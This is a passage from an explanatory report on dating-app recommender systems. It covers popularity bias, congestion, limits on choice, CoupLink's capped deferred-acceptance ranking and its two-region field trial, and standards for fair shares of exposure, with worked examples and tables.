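Switching to like rates solves only part of the problem, because the app still has to estimate them from reactions to the profiles it chose to show. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno, 2025) describes how this affects collaborative filtering, which predicts what people will like from the choices of others with similar tastes. If few men have seen Dana, the software has few reactions to use in predicting who else might like her. The usual tests may not reveal the problem, because they use the same skewed records.

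Inverse propensity scoring estimates what would have happened if the app had shown all pairs equally often. It weights each recorded reaction by one divided by the probability that the app would show that pair. Suppose 1,000 men could have seen Clara and Dana, and the app showed Clara to 80% of them and Dana to 20%. Clara got 160 likes and Dana got 32. If all 1,000 men had seen both women, the expected totals would be 160 ÷ 0.8 = 200 likes for Clara and 32 ÷ 0.2 = 160 for Dana.

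The correction becomes unstable when display probabilities are tiny. If the app had shown Dana to one man in 500, each like would count as 500, and a single like would distort the result. Kawamura and colleagues limit this by dividing by the total of the weights and, optionally, by capping the largest ones. Weighting cannot correct for pairs that the app would never show, so the method needs some random exposure. It also needs accurate display probabilities, which the app may have to estimate.

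In tests on synthetic data, the correction reduced the Gini coefficient for exposure from 0.708 to 0.535. Coverage of less popular users rose from 0.504 to 0.763, and a standard score for ranking quality rose slightly, from 0.299 to 0.307. The method also improved ranking quality on DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The results are encouraging, but neither dataset records how people behave on a dating app.

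Better estimates don't stop a greedy method from concentrating exposure. Even if the app had the exact probabilities for the three women (0.5, 0.4 and 0.3), it would still show Clara to all three men.

### Popularity bias on a South Korean platform

In *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, Çeldir, Cho and Hwang (2024) examined a major dating platform's recommendations and asked why a company might favour popular users. Çeldir's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023), contains a longer version of the study. Its data cover 198,857 men and 39,939 women in South Korea over 15 months, although Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023) gives the period as three months.

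Every day the platform sent each user two cards, each with a photo and a few basic facts about a member of the opposite sex. Users paid to open a card and see the full profile, and paid again to send a message. The recipient could accept the message for free, which opened a chat. A message is therefore similar to a like, and an accepted message is a match. Users also rated the people they saw on a scale from 1 to 5. Çeldir calls users popular if their average rating is above the average for their sex.

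Each extra point in a user's average rating was associated with being recommended 64% more often, after adjusting for sex, age, region, religion, smoking, time on the platform and whether the user had a verified name. At that rate, someone rated 4 would be recommended about 2.7 times as often as someone rated 2.

The true figure may be lower. The lowest rating in the data is 0, on a scale that starts at 1, and the lowest height is also 0, so the dataset seems to use 0 for missing values. People the platform rarely showed were the most likely to have no ratings, so treating them as extremely unattractive would make the link between popularity and exposure look stronger than it was. The analysis also doesn't adjust for how often people logged in.

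Popular users were harder to match with. Popular women accepted 7.8% of the messages they received, while other women accepted 13%. Popular men accepted 38.7% and other men accepted 45.2%, a smaller relative difference.

### Why a company might favour popular users

Çeldir, Cho and Hwang built a mathematical model of the platform as a three-stage game. First, the platform decides what share of the women it shows to men should come from a popular group rather than a less popular group of the same size. Next, users decide whether to message the people they see, based on how much they would value a match, how likely the other person is to accept, what the message costs and how content they would be to stay single. Finally, the recipients accept or reject the messages. The more messages people receive, the choosier they become, which the researchers call the congestion effect.

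The model is easiest to follow without congestion. A man's probability of messaging a woman he sees is then:

**probability of a message = (probability she accepts × average value of the match) − cost of the message**

Suppose a match is worth 1 on average with a popular woman and 0.5 with a less popular one, and sending a message reduces the sender's payoff by 0.05. Less popular women accept half of the messages they receive. Showing one of them leads to a message with probability 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.2, and to a match with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

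If popular women accept 37.5% of messages, a man shown one of them messages her with probability 0.325 and matches with her with probability 0.12. Both probabilities are higher than for other women, so a platform would favour popular women whether it earned money from messages or aimed for matches. If popular women accept only 27.5%, the probability of a message is 0.225, still higher than for other women, but the probability of a match drops to 0.06, which is lower. A platform that earns money from messages would still favour popular women, while one that aims for matches would favour the others. At an acceptance rate of 25%, men message both groups equally often. Below that, men message popular women less often than other women, and the researchers call popular women "out of reach".

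Congestion reduces the benefit of concentrating attention on either group, because each additional message makes the recipient less likely to accept the others. Çeldir calculated the best policy for many combinations of values. Both kinds of platform favoured popular women when congestion was weak and moved towards equal treatment as it grew stronger. On average, the platform that maximised revenue favoured popular women more. The exact results with congestion call for some caution, because the dissertation's formula for messages to less popular women includes a factor for extra attractiveness that should apply only to popular women. This error doesn't affect the worked example here, which assumes no congestion.

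In a two-period extension of the model, couples who match leave, and a high match rate attracts new users. A platform with a lot of room to grow then gains more from producing matches, even if it only wants revenue, so its recommendations become less biased toward popular users. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, popularity bias may increase as a platform matures. This is a prediction from the model, and the researchers did not follow a real platform over time.

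### What the simulations compared

To test the theory with real behaviour, the researchers trained a model to predict whether each user would open another user's card, send them a message and accept a message from them. They then simulated 15 months of recommendations for a random subset of users under three policies. The revenue policy ranked people by the probability that the viewer would open the card and send a message. The match policy multiplied this by the probability that the recipient would accept. The third policy, which the study calls unbiased, chose people at random.

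| Simulated result | Revenue policy | Match policy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular share of women shown to men | 69% | 52% | 45% |
| Messages from men | 561,462 | 453,686 | 242,881 |
| Matches from those messages | 81,295 | 111,845 | 35,887 |
| Popular share of men shown to women | 68% | 66% | 43% |
| Messages from women | 99,870 | 97,799 | 36,089 |
| Matches from those messages | 44,793 | 45,443 | 16,316 |

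Random choice produced 59% fewer matches than the revenue policy and 67% fewer than the match policy. This is the evidence for the study's best-known conclusion, that some bias against unpopular users can increase both platform revenue and users' chances of finding a partner.

However, random choice removes personalisation along with popularity bias. A man is shown a random woman even when the software can predict fairly well whom he would like and who would like him back. When the platform shows women to men, the match policy produces three times as many matches as random choice, although popular women make up only 52% of those shown, compared with 45% under random choice. Picking from the popular group more often could, on its own, have raised matches by at most 16%. The rest of the increase came from pairing people better, from showing the most responsive women in each group very often,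 or from both. Dividing women into two groups is too crude to separate these explanations.

However, the table includes a case in which less popularity bias goes with more matches. When the platform shows women to men, moving from the revenue policy to the match policy reduces the share of popular women from 69% to 52% and increases matches by 38%. This happens because popular women reject so many of the messages that the revenue policy brings them. The two policies hardly differ when the platform shows men to women, since popular men are only slightly choosier than other men.

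The published article claims that unbiased recommendations reduce matches and revenue, provided that evaluating incoming messages takes users little effort and popular users are not out of reach. The first condition is plausible on this platform, where messages cost money and the average woman received about 11 in the 15 months. It is much less plausible on a free app; women on the Czech app in Brno averaged 35 likes in one month. The simulations also seem to give each pair a fixed probability of acceptance, so a woman with 500 messages is as likely to accept the next one as she would be with five.

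The evidence on the second condition is weak. Çeldir reports that the percentage of messages users sent rose as the recipient's rating climbed above their own, up to a gap of about two points, and then fell. The fall could mean that people gave up on those they considered too attractive for them, but it may also have occurred because the platform showed fewer pairs with wider gaps. The average woman's rating was 3.69 and the average man's was 1.93, so a typical man was looking at women rated nearly two points higher than he was.

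### When attention runs out

The three-candidate example gives the opposite answer if the women have limited time. Suppose the men like whomever they see, and Clara, Dana and Eva return a like with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 after looking at the man's profile. Each woman can look at only one man's profile tomorrow. If all three men see Clara, she gets three likes but can consider only one, so the app can expect 0.5 matches. If each man sees a different woman, the app can still expect 1.2.

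The gap grows with the number of users. With 100 men and 100 women, and a probability of 0.4 for every woman except Clara, the greedy method still produces 0.5 expected matches, while sharing produces about 40. Rios and Torrico (2023), in *Platform Design in Curated Dating Markets*, prove that greedy ranking can produce an arbitrarily small share of the possible matches. They also prove that, in their two-period model, a method that looks one period ahead always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected number of matches. A later paper, *The Dating Heuristic*, extends this guarantee to longer periods under additional assumptions.

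Real apps are probably far from the worst case. Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, tested a look-ahead method with an American dating app that had about 800,000 active users and typically showed each of them three profiles a day. The method jointly chooses which profiles to show each user. It estimates who will log in, who will like whom and who will like them back, and accounts for how many waiting likes each person will have room to see the next day.

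The method also accounts for how recent matches affect people's behavior. Someone with several new matches may be busy talking to them, or may expect to find somebody better. This effect is hard to measure because an app can't assign matches at random, and a good date outside the app could affect both a person's matches and their willingness to like others.

Rios and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rule change the app made in May 2019. Before the change, the app showed users only admirers who had been active in the previous 45 days. Afterwards it also showed inactive admirers, and anyone who liked one of them got a match immediately. The researchers compared 6,412 users who saw inactive admirers with 8,398 similar users who did not see theirs for unrelated reasons, such as the admirer having moved to another region. Seeing inactive admirers led to about 0.23 extra matches per user.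 Each extra match reduced the probability of liking a profile in the next session by 3.2% to 6.3%, apparently in percentage points. The comparison covered only a few days, too short a time for users to realise that their new matches weren't going to reply.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between matches and likes, and it supports the idea that attention is limited. It does not show how someone with dozens of matches would behave, because there were so few extra matches.

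In simulations based on 852 women and 865 men in Houston, the look-ahead method produced 42% more matches than the app's own algorithm and 13.5% more than greedy ranking by match probability. Rios and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the improvement over the app's algorithm to finding better pairs and the rest to accounting for the effect of recent matches.

The researchers then tested the method on real users. For one week in August 2020, the app used it in Houston and kept its existing algorithm in Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth. Houston's matches rose from 704 in the previous week to 890, while the combined total for the other two markets barely changed, from 2,014 to 2,004. The researchers estimate that the method increased matches by 27%. Likes in Houston fell by 9%, so the method would have looked like a failure if judged by likes. A second test, in Austin, also increased matches.

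The test lasted only a week, but the increase in matches appears to have come from new likes rather than from old ones still waiting for an answer. Matches from likes sent in earlier weeks numbered 415 in the week before the test and 403 during it. Matches from likes sent and answered within the same week rose from 267 to 436.

The field test is good evidence that choosing people's lists together can produce more matches, but only indirect evidence about spreading exposure. The method gave about a third more places to people who had already liked the viewer, which can increase matches whether or not those people are popular. It could choose only 38% of the profiles because the app's other rules determined the rest. Rios and colleagues do not report whether exposure became more equal or how many people received the additional matches.

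### Using prices to divide attention

Economists have another way to stop everyone from pursuing the same person, called matching with transferable utility. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki, 2022) applies this model, in which partners can compensate each other with money or gifts. The compensation works like a price. If more men want Clara than she can accept, the price of matching with her rises and some of them turn to other women. Prices adjust until demand from the two sides is equal for every pairing.

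In the three-candidate example, prices of 0.2 for Clara, 0.1 for Dana and nothing for Eva would leave every man with 0.3 whichever woman he chose. Even a slight difference in taste would then decide who saw whom. The software calculates these prices, which no user pays, to find a set of pairings that takes competition into account, and it bases its recommendations on those pairings.

*Fast and Examination-agnostic Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (2023) tests a recommender of this kind on synthetic data and data from a Japanese dating platform. The recommender produced more expected matches than conventional reciprocal recommenders and at least as many as an earlier method designed for matching markets. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* describes the price-based method as intended to increase expected matches while reducing popularity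 bias. The method still maximises a total, unlike Nash social welfare, which gives more weight to people who have few matches. The gains were calculated from estimated preferences, so they are weaker evidence than matches counted in a live test.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Çeldir, Cho and Hwang compare personalised recommendations with random ones, and the personalised ones perform much better. Rios and colleagues and the studies based on prices keep personalisation but change how the lists are coordinated across users. Random exposure can therefore reduce matches even if carefully shared exposure increases them.

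Assumptions about what happens to a popular person's likes matter just as much, as the three-candidate example shows. In each row of this table, the men like whomever they see, and the women return likes with the same probabilities as before.

| How each woman handles her likes | Expected matches if all three men see Clara | Expected matches if each man sees a different woman |
|---|---|---|
| Considers every man and can match with all of them | 1.5 | 1.2 |
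| Considers the men one by one and stops at her first match | 0.875 | 1.2 |
| Considers only one man | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Showing Clara to everyone produces more matches only if her probability of matching with each of the three men stays above 0.4 on average. That probability is 0.5 if her attention is unlimited and 0.17 if she considers only one man. Real behaviour probably lies between these extremes.

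*The Dating Heuristic* groups the popularity-bias study with models in which users leave after one match. That is true of the two-period version of the study's model, but in the main version users can accept several messages. The difference matters because a limit of one match makes it less useful to show Clara to all three men, as in the middle row of the table.

The simulations by Rios and colleagues come closest to separating popularity from personalisation. The researchers limited how many times a day the greedy method could show each profile, and how many unanswered likes a person could have before it stopped showing them. The method produced the most matches with limits of ten appearances a day and five unanswered likes, so even for maximising total matches, it worked best when it limited how much popular people were shown.

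## When one person receives too many matches

A ranking that maximises total matches gives Clara's hundredth match the same weight as Dana's first, even if Clara never writes to the hundredth man. Congestion occurs when a person receives more likes or matches than they can attend to. The economist Alvin Roth uses the word more broadly, for any market where people have too little time to find, assess and complete the many deals open to them.

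Congestion wastes effort on both sides. In *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets*, Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria (2021) model a market where it takes effort both to apply and to look at applications. They say the model fits heterosexual online dating well, where men are usually expected to apply. One more application slightly improves a man's own chances but makes it harder for other men to get an answer. When looking at applications takes little effort, applicants send a great many that nobody reads, which the researchers call a "tragedy of the commons". When applying takes little effort, the people on the other side waste time on applicants who have already found somebody.

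Arnosti and colleagues find that limiting applications can make one side much better off, usually with little or no harm to the other, and sometimes helps both. The benefit comes from the effort people save. The limit slightly reduces the number of matches, so a company that judged it by that number would reject it.

Hinge limits unanswered conversations instead. In May 2024, Hinge (2024) announced a test of Your Turn Limits, which required users with eight or more people waiting for a reply to answer someone or end a conversation before making new connections. The company launched the feature worldwide that September (Hinge, 2024). Users who reach the limit cannot send or receive new likes, according to Hinge's *What is Your Turn Limits*. The company says that responses increased in the test, but it does not give the size of the increase in its announcements. The limit takes effect only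 once someone has a backlog, whereas a recommender can act earlier by showing that person to fewer people.

### Why fewer choices can help

Limiting choice can make people better off even if reading profiles takes no time or effort. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) shows this with a model in which every man meets *N* women and every woman meets *N* men. Each person learns how much they would like being with each candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can make one offer. Two people match only if they make offers to each other. Each person also puts a value on staying single, and makes no offer if they value no candidate more highly.

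A larger *N* has two opposing effects. The choice effect is that Ben's favourite among ten women will probably suit him better than his favourite among two. The competition effect is that his favourite has also met ten men, so she is less likely to choose him. Before anyone knows her tastes, she is equally likely to pick any of the *N* men or nobody, so the chance that she returns Ben's offer is 1/(*N* + 1).

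If every liking and every value of staying single is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives this payoff for someone who values staying single at *a*:

**expected payoff = a × [1 − (1 − aᴺ)/(N + 1)] + N(1 − aᴺ⁺¹)/(N + 1)²**

The first term is the value of staying single multiplied by the chance of doing so. The second is the value contributed by matches. The table shows the result for someone who gets nothing from being single and for someone who is quite happy alone.

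| Candidates each person meets | Chance that an offer is returned | Payoff if staying single is worth 0 | Payoff if staying single is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.812 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 0.811 |

The person who gets nothing from being single does best with one candidate, because a rejection would leave them with nothing, while the person who is happier alone does best with four and loses little when an offer fails. Halaburda and colleagues prove that everyone has a point beyond which more candidates make them worse off, and that this point is never lower for people who are happier alone.

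Ben gains from the limit on the women's choices, not his own. If he alone agreed to look at fewer profiles, he would lose the benefit of a wider choice and face as much competition as before, so he needs the platform to restrict everybody.

The model was meant to explain why eHarmony's American customers paid over 25% more than Match.com's, even though eHarmony let members see only seven new candidates and Match.com offered its whole database (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2014, an early draft). In the model, people who dislike being single join the restricted site, and they are also more likely to accept each other. eHarmony also claimed to have a better matching algorithm, so the price difference doesn't prove that people were paying for less choice.

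One offer per person is an extreme assumption, but the researchers get the same pattern when people can send two tentative offers before a final one. A more important limitation for dating apps is that the main model has no popular people, because how much one man likes a particular woman is unrelated to how much other men like her. If everyone agreed completely about who was attractive, and the most attractive people also valued being single the most, the number of candidates would make no difference in the model. Simulations with partial agreement gave results like those of the main model. The model explains why restricting everyone's choices can help, but it does not show what an app should do about a few people who receive most of the likes.

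An app can also decide which groups of people meet. In *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (2021), Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues divide a market into small separate groups, each with only one type of person on one of its two sides. They prove that this design achieves at least a quarter of the highest possible total welfare, even though it severely restricts choice. The design did substantially better than this minimum in simulations. The proof assumes that both members of a couple value the relationship equally, which rules out one-sided attraction.

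### Experiments with choice

People seem to respond to both choice and competition. *Effects of Market Size and Competition in Two-Sided Markets* describes an experiment in which a dating platform told users the minimum number of men and women near them. Users became more selective when they learned of more potential partners and less selective when they learned of more rivals. The model by Halaburda and colleagues leaves out the response to rivals, since people in it always choose their favourite however many rivals they have.

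In *The Secret to Finding a Match*, Jung, Lim and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned users of a South Korean dating platform to four groups with different limits on how many candidates men and women could view and select. Users could interact only with members of their own group, so one group's limits did not affect the others. The experiment had 6,327 participants, according to HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work.

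Giving men more choice produced the most activity, while giving women more choice increased matches the most. According to HKUST's summary, men became more selective when they had more choice, and women became less selective. An app designed to increase activity would therefore set different limits from one designed to increase matches. The experiment also shows that tighter limits don't always increase matches. It did not measure whether people were happier with their matches.

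### Discounting a match for its competitors

A limit on choice applies even to people who don't receive too many matches. Sekiya and colleagues instead give a match less weight when the other person has many others. They assume that a woman who gets several matches on the same day pursues one at random and drops the rest. The one she pursues is an effective match.

Suppose Ben matches with Clara, who also has *X* other matches that day. His match is effective with probability 1/(1 + *X*). Nobody knows *X* in advance, but if her matches are independent and each is unlikely, it approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many rare events occur. Write *m* for Clara's expected number of matches. Averaging over every possible number *k* of other matches gives the discount:

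**average of 1/(1 + X) = sum over k of [1/(k + 1)] × [mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!] = (1 − e⁻ᵐ)/m**

Clara has one effective match if she gets any matches that day. If she expects *m* matches, this happens with probability 1 − e⁻ᵐ, so each match is worth an average of (1 − e⁻ᵐ)/*m* effective matches. That value is 0.95 when she expects 0.1 matches, 0.63 when she expects one, 0.32 when she expects three, and 0.10 when she expects ten.

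Suppose an app can produce six expected matches. If two women get three expected matches each, the total is 2 × (1 − e⁻³) = 1.90 effective matches. If ten women get 0.6 each, the total is 10 × (1 − e⁻⁰·⁶) = 4.51. Both distributions would score the same if the app only counted expected matches.

Total effective matches are the expected number of women who get at least one match. Sekiya and colleagues also report the share of women with a match, and they acknowledge that the two measures are closely linked when calculated from real behaviour. An improvement in both therefore does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

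### Does anyone pursue one match at random?

CoupLink cannot observe which matches turn into relationships, so the random choice is an assumption. It is probably wrong in several ways, and the resulting errors are not all in the same direction.

Clara is more likely to pursue the man she likes best. If her liking for each match is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of *k* matches is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, so extra matches still help her. In the six-match example, the women's total payoff is then 1.37 if two women have the matches and 2.48 if ten do. Spreading the matches out is still better, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.4.

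She may also talk to several men at once. If every woman can keep up three conversations, the two women pursue 4.66 matches between them and the ten women pursue 5.96. The advantage of spreading matches shrinks to 28%, so the case for a cap depends a lot on how many conversations people can manage.

However, the formula resets every morning, so it doesn't account for matches from previous days. A woman who gets one match a day for a week may have seven conversations going, but the formula doesn't discount any of those matches for the others. It also assumes that everyone with a match pursues somebody, but CoupLink's busiest users often don't.

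Discounting later matches is still more realistic than valuing a woman's hundredth match as much as her first. Later matches are worth less to anyone with limited attention, but the exact size of the discount is a guess.

### Likes and matches on CoupLink

Sekiya and colleagues simulated different rankings using the predictions that CoupLink's live models made on 7 April 2025. The sample had about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and the app could show each man 65 women. As in the earlier examples, men send the likes and women return them.

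Ranking women by the probability that a man would like them produced 5.384 likes per woman per day, but only 0.0401 matches per man. Ranking by the probability of a match produced 3.693 likes per woman and 0.1231 matches per man, which is about a third fewer likes and three times as many matches. After accounting for there being more men than women, the first ranking produced roughly one match for every 84 likes and the second one for every 19.

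Ranking by likes does badly because it ignores whether the woman will log in and whether she will return the like. Switching to ranking by matches also raised effective matches from 0.0241 to 0.0579 per man. For this app, that switch made far more difference than any of the caps the researchers later tested.

Ranking by match probability still sends a lot of attention to a few women, because women who log in often and accept nearly everybody have a high match probability with almost any man. CoupLink's existing system is close to this ranking, with some adjustments to reduce congestion. In the simulation, only about half of the existing system's matches counted as effective.

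### Capping expected matches

The obvious remedy is to limit how many men can see each woman. Deferred acceptance, the procedure behind Gale-Shapley, can enforce such a limit. Sekiya and colleagues tried this in a smaller simulated market with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, where each man saw 25 profiles. When each woman could appear at most 25 times, everyone got almost the same exposure, but effective matches were no higher than without a cap (0.2312 per man compared with 0.2317). The cap relieved congestion but also removed too many promising pairs. Raising the cap to 40 increased effective matches to 0.2436 per man.

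Appearances are also the wrong thing to limit. Clara does not know how many men have seen her profile, but she does notice her likes and matches. A hundred appearances might bring one woman five matches and another none. The researchers therefore designed exposure-constrained deferred acceptance, which limits the number of likes or matches a woman is expected to receive. With a limit on matches, it works like this:

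1. The software takes a man who still has free places on his list and finds the highest-ranked woman who has not yet turned him down, even partly.
2. He proposes to her for a full place, or for whatever part of a place he has left.
3. The software compares him with the men she already holds. It accepts men in her order of preference, and each uses up part of her limit equal to his probability of matching with her. The last man to fit may get only part of a place, and she rejects everyone below him.
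4. The process repeats until every man has a full list or has nobody left to ask.

When both sides rank each other by match probability, the software can again use the greedy shortcut. It goes once through all possible pairs, from the most likely match to the least likely, and gives each pair the smallest of three amounts: one full place, the places the man has left, and the woman's remaining limit divided by the pair's match probability.

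Suppose Karl, Ben and Tom each have one place, and Clara and Dana each have a limit of 0.85 expected matches. The men's probabilities of matching with Clara are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, and with Dana they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Karl and Clara come first on the list, so Karl gets a full place with her and uses 0.6 of her limit, which leaves 0.25. Ben and Clara come next, but the remaining 0.25 allows him only half a place (0.25 ÷ 0.5), which can be read as a 50% chance that he sees her. Clara has now reached her limit, so the software skips her pairing with Tom and gives him a full place with Dana. Ben's other half-place also goes to Dana.

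The limit reduces the expected number of matches from 1.55, when all three men see Clara, to 1.40. But it raises the expected number of effective matches from 0.89 to 1.19, because Clara's chance of at least one match falls only from 0.89 to 0.70, while Dana's rises from zero to 0.49. These figures are exact, because the Poisson formula is less accurate when probabilities are this high. All three men are better off by this measure. Tom is more likely to match with Clara than with Dana, but he faces less competition for Dana's attention, so his chance of an effective match rises from about 0.25 to 0.37.

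### Fewer matches, more effective ones

In the larger simulation, the researchers tried many values for each cap and kept those that gave the most effective matches.

| Simulated ranking (daily averages) | Matches per man | Effective matches per man | Men with at least one match | Women with at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match probability, no cap | 0.1231 | 0.0579 | 5.08% | 8.57% |
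| CoupLink's existing system | 0.1182 | 0.0584 | 4.93% | 8.63% |
| Cap of 140 appearances | 0.1033 | 0.0605 | 4.24% | 9.04% |
| Cap of 22 expected likes | 0.1054 | 0.0603 | 4.24% | 9.12% |
| Cap of 1.5 expected matches | 0.0928 | 0.0623 | 4.01% | 9.32% |

The cap on expected matches did best for effective matches and for women. Compared with CoupLink's existing system, it reduced matches by 21% and increased effective matches by 7%. The share of women with at least one match rose by 8%.

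The share of men with at least one match fell by 19%. Sekiya and colleagues use this measure mainly to judge outcomes for women, because a man gains little from matching with a woman who already has too many matches. That is reasonable if she ignores most of her matches, but if she would have talked to several of the men, the cap takes opportunities away from men who already had few. The sizes of the loss and the gain both depend on the same doubtful assumption.

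A cap can also go too far. Tomita warns that too much emphasis on reducing congestion may leave some users dissatisfied with less attractive recommendations. Tomita's method, MODE, is designed to give each person the best list for their own interests, holding fixed what everyone else sees and does. In tests on synthetic and real data, it came close to this goal and still produced a high expected number of matches.

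CoupLink's cap was loose. Under it, women averaged 0.15 expected matches a day, a tenth of the limit, so the cap affected only the few who would otherwise have had far more. Effective matches fell when the cap was much tighter or much looser. This fits the result from the smaller market, where almost equal exposure did no better than no cap.

### The field experiment

CoupLink tested the cap of 1.5 expected matches on real users from 13 to 26 January 2026. Anyone who opened the recommendation feature in Kanto got the new ranking. Users in Kansai-Tokai, a group of ten prefectures that includes Osaka and Kyoto, kept the existing system. CoupLink did not tell users which version they had.

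The researchers chose whole regions because users of a dating app affect each other. If half the men in Tokyo had received the new ranking, the likes they sent would have changed how busy the women were, which would have affected the other half of the men too. Only 0.003% of users moved between the two regions during the study.

The analysis compares the change in Kanto with the change in Kansai-Tokai over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. If likes rose by 0.5 in Kanto and by 0.2 in Kansai-Tokai, the estimated effect would be 0.3. Subtracting one change from the other removes the influence of lasting differences between the regions and of anything that affected both equally, such as a national holiday.

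Predicted outcomes use the models' probabilities when the app draws up its lists. Realised outcomes and message figures count what users did in the following two weeks.

| Estimated effect in Kanto (daily averages) | Predicted | Realised, all women | Realised, without the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches per man | −0.003 | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Effective matches per man | +0.001 | +0.002 | +0.003 |
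| Share of men with a match | −0.001 | −0.001 | +0.002 |
| Share of women with a match | +0.004 | +0.003 | +0.005 |
| Likes received per woman | +0.415 | +0.264 | +0.334 |
| Messages sent per man | not predicted | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Messages sent per woman | not predicted | −0.004 | 0.000 |

The predicted outcomes all changed as the simulations had suggested. This confirms that the software rearranged the lists as intended, but the predictions would have changed in the same way even if nobody had responded to the new lists.

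The changes were much smaller than in the simulation, where matches fell by 0.025 per man and effective matches rose by 0.004. One possible reason is that the trial had fewer men for each woman, so fewer women would reach the cap. The trial's registration lists 4,438 men and 11,685 women in Kanto, whereas the simulation had more men than women, but the two counts may define active users differently.

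Among the realised outcomes for all women, only the increase in likes is clearly different from zero. The estimates for matches and effective matches have the expected signs but are too imprecise to rule out no effect. More likes are also weak evidence of success, because the ranking that produced the most likes on the app produced the fewest matches.

Messaging fell slightly. The declines in messages sent per woman and in the share of men who sent any message were on the edge of statistical significance, while those in messages sent per man and in the share of women who sent any were not significant. These results give no evidence that the new matches led to more conversation.

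### Leaving out the busiest women

Sekiya and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the top 0.1% of receiver-days (a receiver-day is one woman's record for one day). Without these records, effective matches rose by a statistically significant amount. The shares of men and women with a match also rose, though the evidence for this was weaker. The effect on messages disappeared. Excluding the top 0.5% or 1% gave similar results.

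Before the trial, the top 0.1% of women in Kanto received 4.6% of all recommendations, or 46 times an equal share. A ranking by match probability favoured them because they were exceptionally likely to return a like. But their matches led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's did. The Czech researchers Topinkova and Diviak removed accounts that accepted every like, since these were probably bots. Some of CoupLink's busiest accounts could also be bots, or they could belong to women who like everyone back and decide later whom to answer.

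The cap works by taking exposure away from the busiest women, so an analysis that leaves them out counts the matches other women gained but not the matches the busiest women lost. Matches per man fell by 0.002 with everyone included and rose by 0.003 without the busiest women. If both averages cover the same men, matches with the busiest women fell by about 0.005 per man, which is more than the 0.003 gained with other women. Losing some matches with the busiest women might not matter much if those matches rarely led anywhere.

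The same comparison for messages suggests that those lost matches had some value. Messages fell in the full sample but not when the busiest women were excluded, so the decline seems to have come from conversations with them. These differences are tiny and imprecise, but they are a reason to treat the full sample as the main result, as Sekiya and colleagues do in their analysis. They call the exclusion a secondary step. Their conclusion that the experiment confirms the expected effects in practice is stronger than the full-sample results support.

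### What the researchers had registered

Registering a trial in advance makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Sekiya and colleagues registered theirs on 12 January 2026, the day before it began. The public entry lists nine primary outcomes, including total matches, the numbers of men and women with a match, likes, and activity after a match. It does not mention excluding the top 0.1%, so that decision appears to have been made later, though the part of the registration that is not public might include it.

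The entry also lists Gini coefficients for men and women as primary outcomes, but the researchers do not report them. These would have been the most direct measure of whether the cap made attention more equal. The share of women with a match is only a partial substitute, because it does not show how the remaining matches were divided.

The researchers later made a seemingly minor change to the entry, renaming the comparison region from Kansai-Chubu to Kansai-Tokai on 7 February, after the trial had ended (change log, AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's register of trials, 2026). Chubu usually means a larger area than Tokai, and it is unclear from the log whether the set of prefectures changed too. The list of outcomes stayed the same.

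### What two regions can show

A computer-generated random number determined which of the two regions got the new ranking. With only one region on each side, though, randomization could not balance out the differences between them. If snow, a local advertising campaign or a new rival app had affected Kanto during those two weeks, its effect would have been mixed up with that of the cap.

Having thousands of users doesn't solve this problem, because everyone in Kanto would have experienced the same local events. The analysis has 56 observations, one for each of the two regions on each of 28 days, but days in the same region are not independent experiments. A test based only on the random assignment would have just two possible assignments to compare, so even a very large effect could not give a p-value below 0.5. Sekiya and colleagues recognise this and call their significance tests suggestive.

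The timing provides some further evidence, because the predicted outcomes changed when the new ranking began and likes moved in the direction the models had forecast. It would be quite a coincidence if a local event had started on the same day and had similar effects to the cap. For matches and messages, where the estimated effects are close to zero, even a small local disturbance could hide a benefit or create the appearance of one. Switching the cap on and off several times in both regions, or testing it in a dozen smaller ones, would make such a coincidence much less likely.

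## Fair shares of exposure

CoupLink's cap reduces the exposure of very busy women because that should produce more effective matches. A company might also spread exposure to benefit people who get little of it, and would then need a standard for each person's fair share. Researchers use several standards, which give different answers even for two users.

### Four standards and two users

Suppose Clara and Dana share one unit of exposure, such as the top place on Ben's list. Showing Clara there leads to a match with probability 0.3, and showing Dana leads to one with probability 0.1. The app can divide the place by showing each woman part of the time.

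An equal split gives each woman half of the exposure. A split in proportion to predicted appeal gives Clara three-quarters, because her predicted chance of matching is three times the other woman's. The table compares these two splits with maximising total matches and with giving both women the same number of matches.

| Rule | Clara's exposure | Dana's exposure | Clara's matches | Dana's matches | Total |
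|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most matches in total | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to appeal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Equal exposure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Equal matches | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

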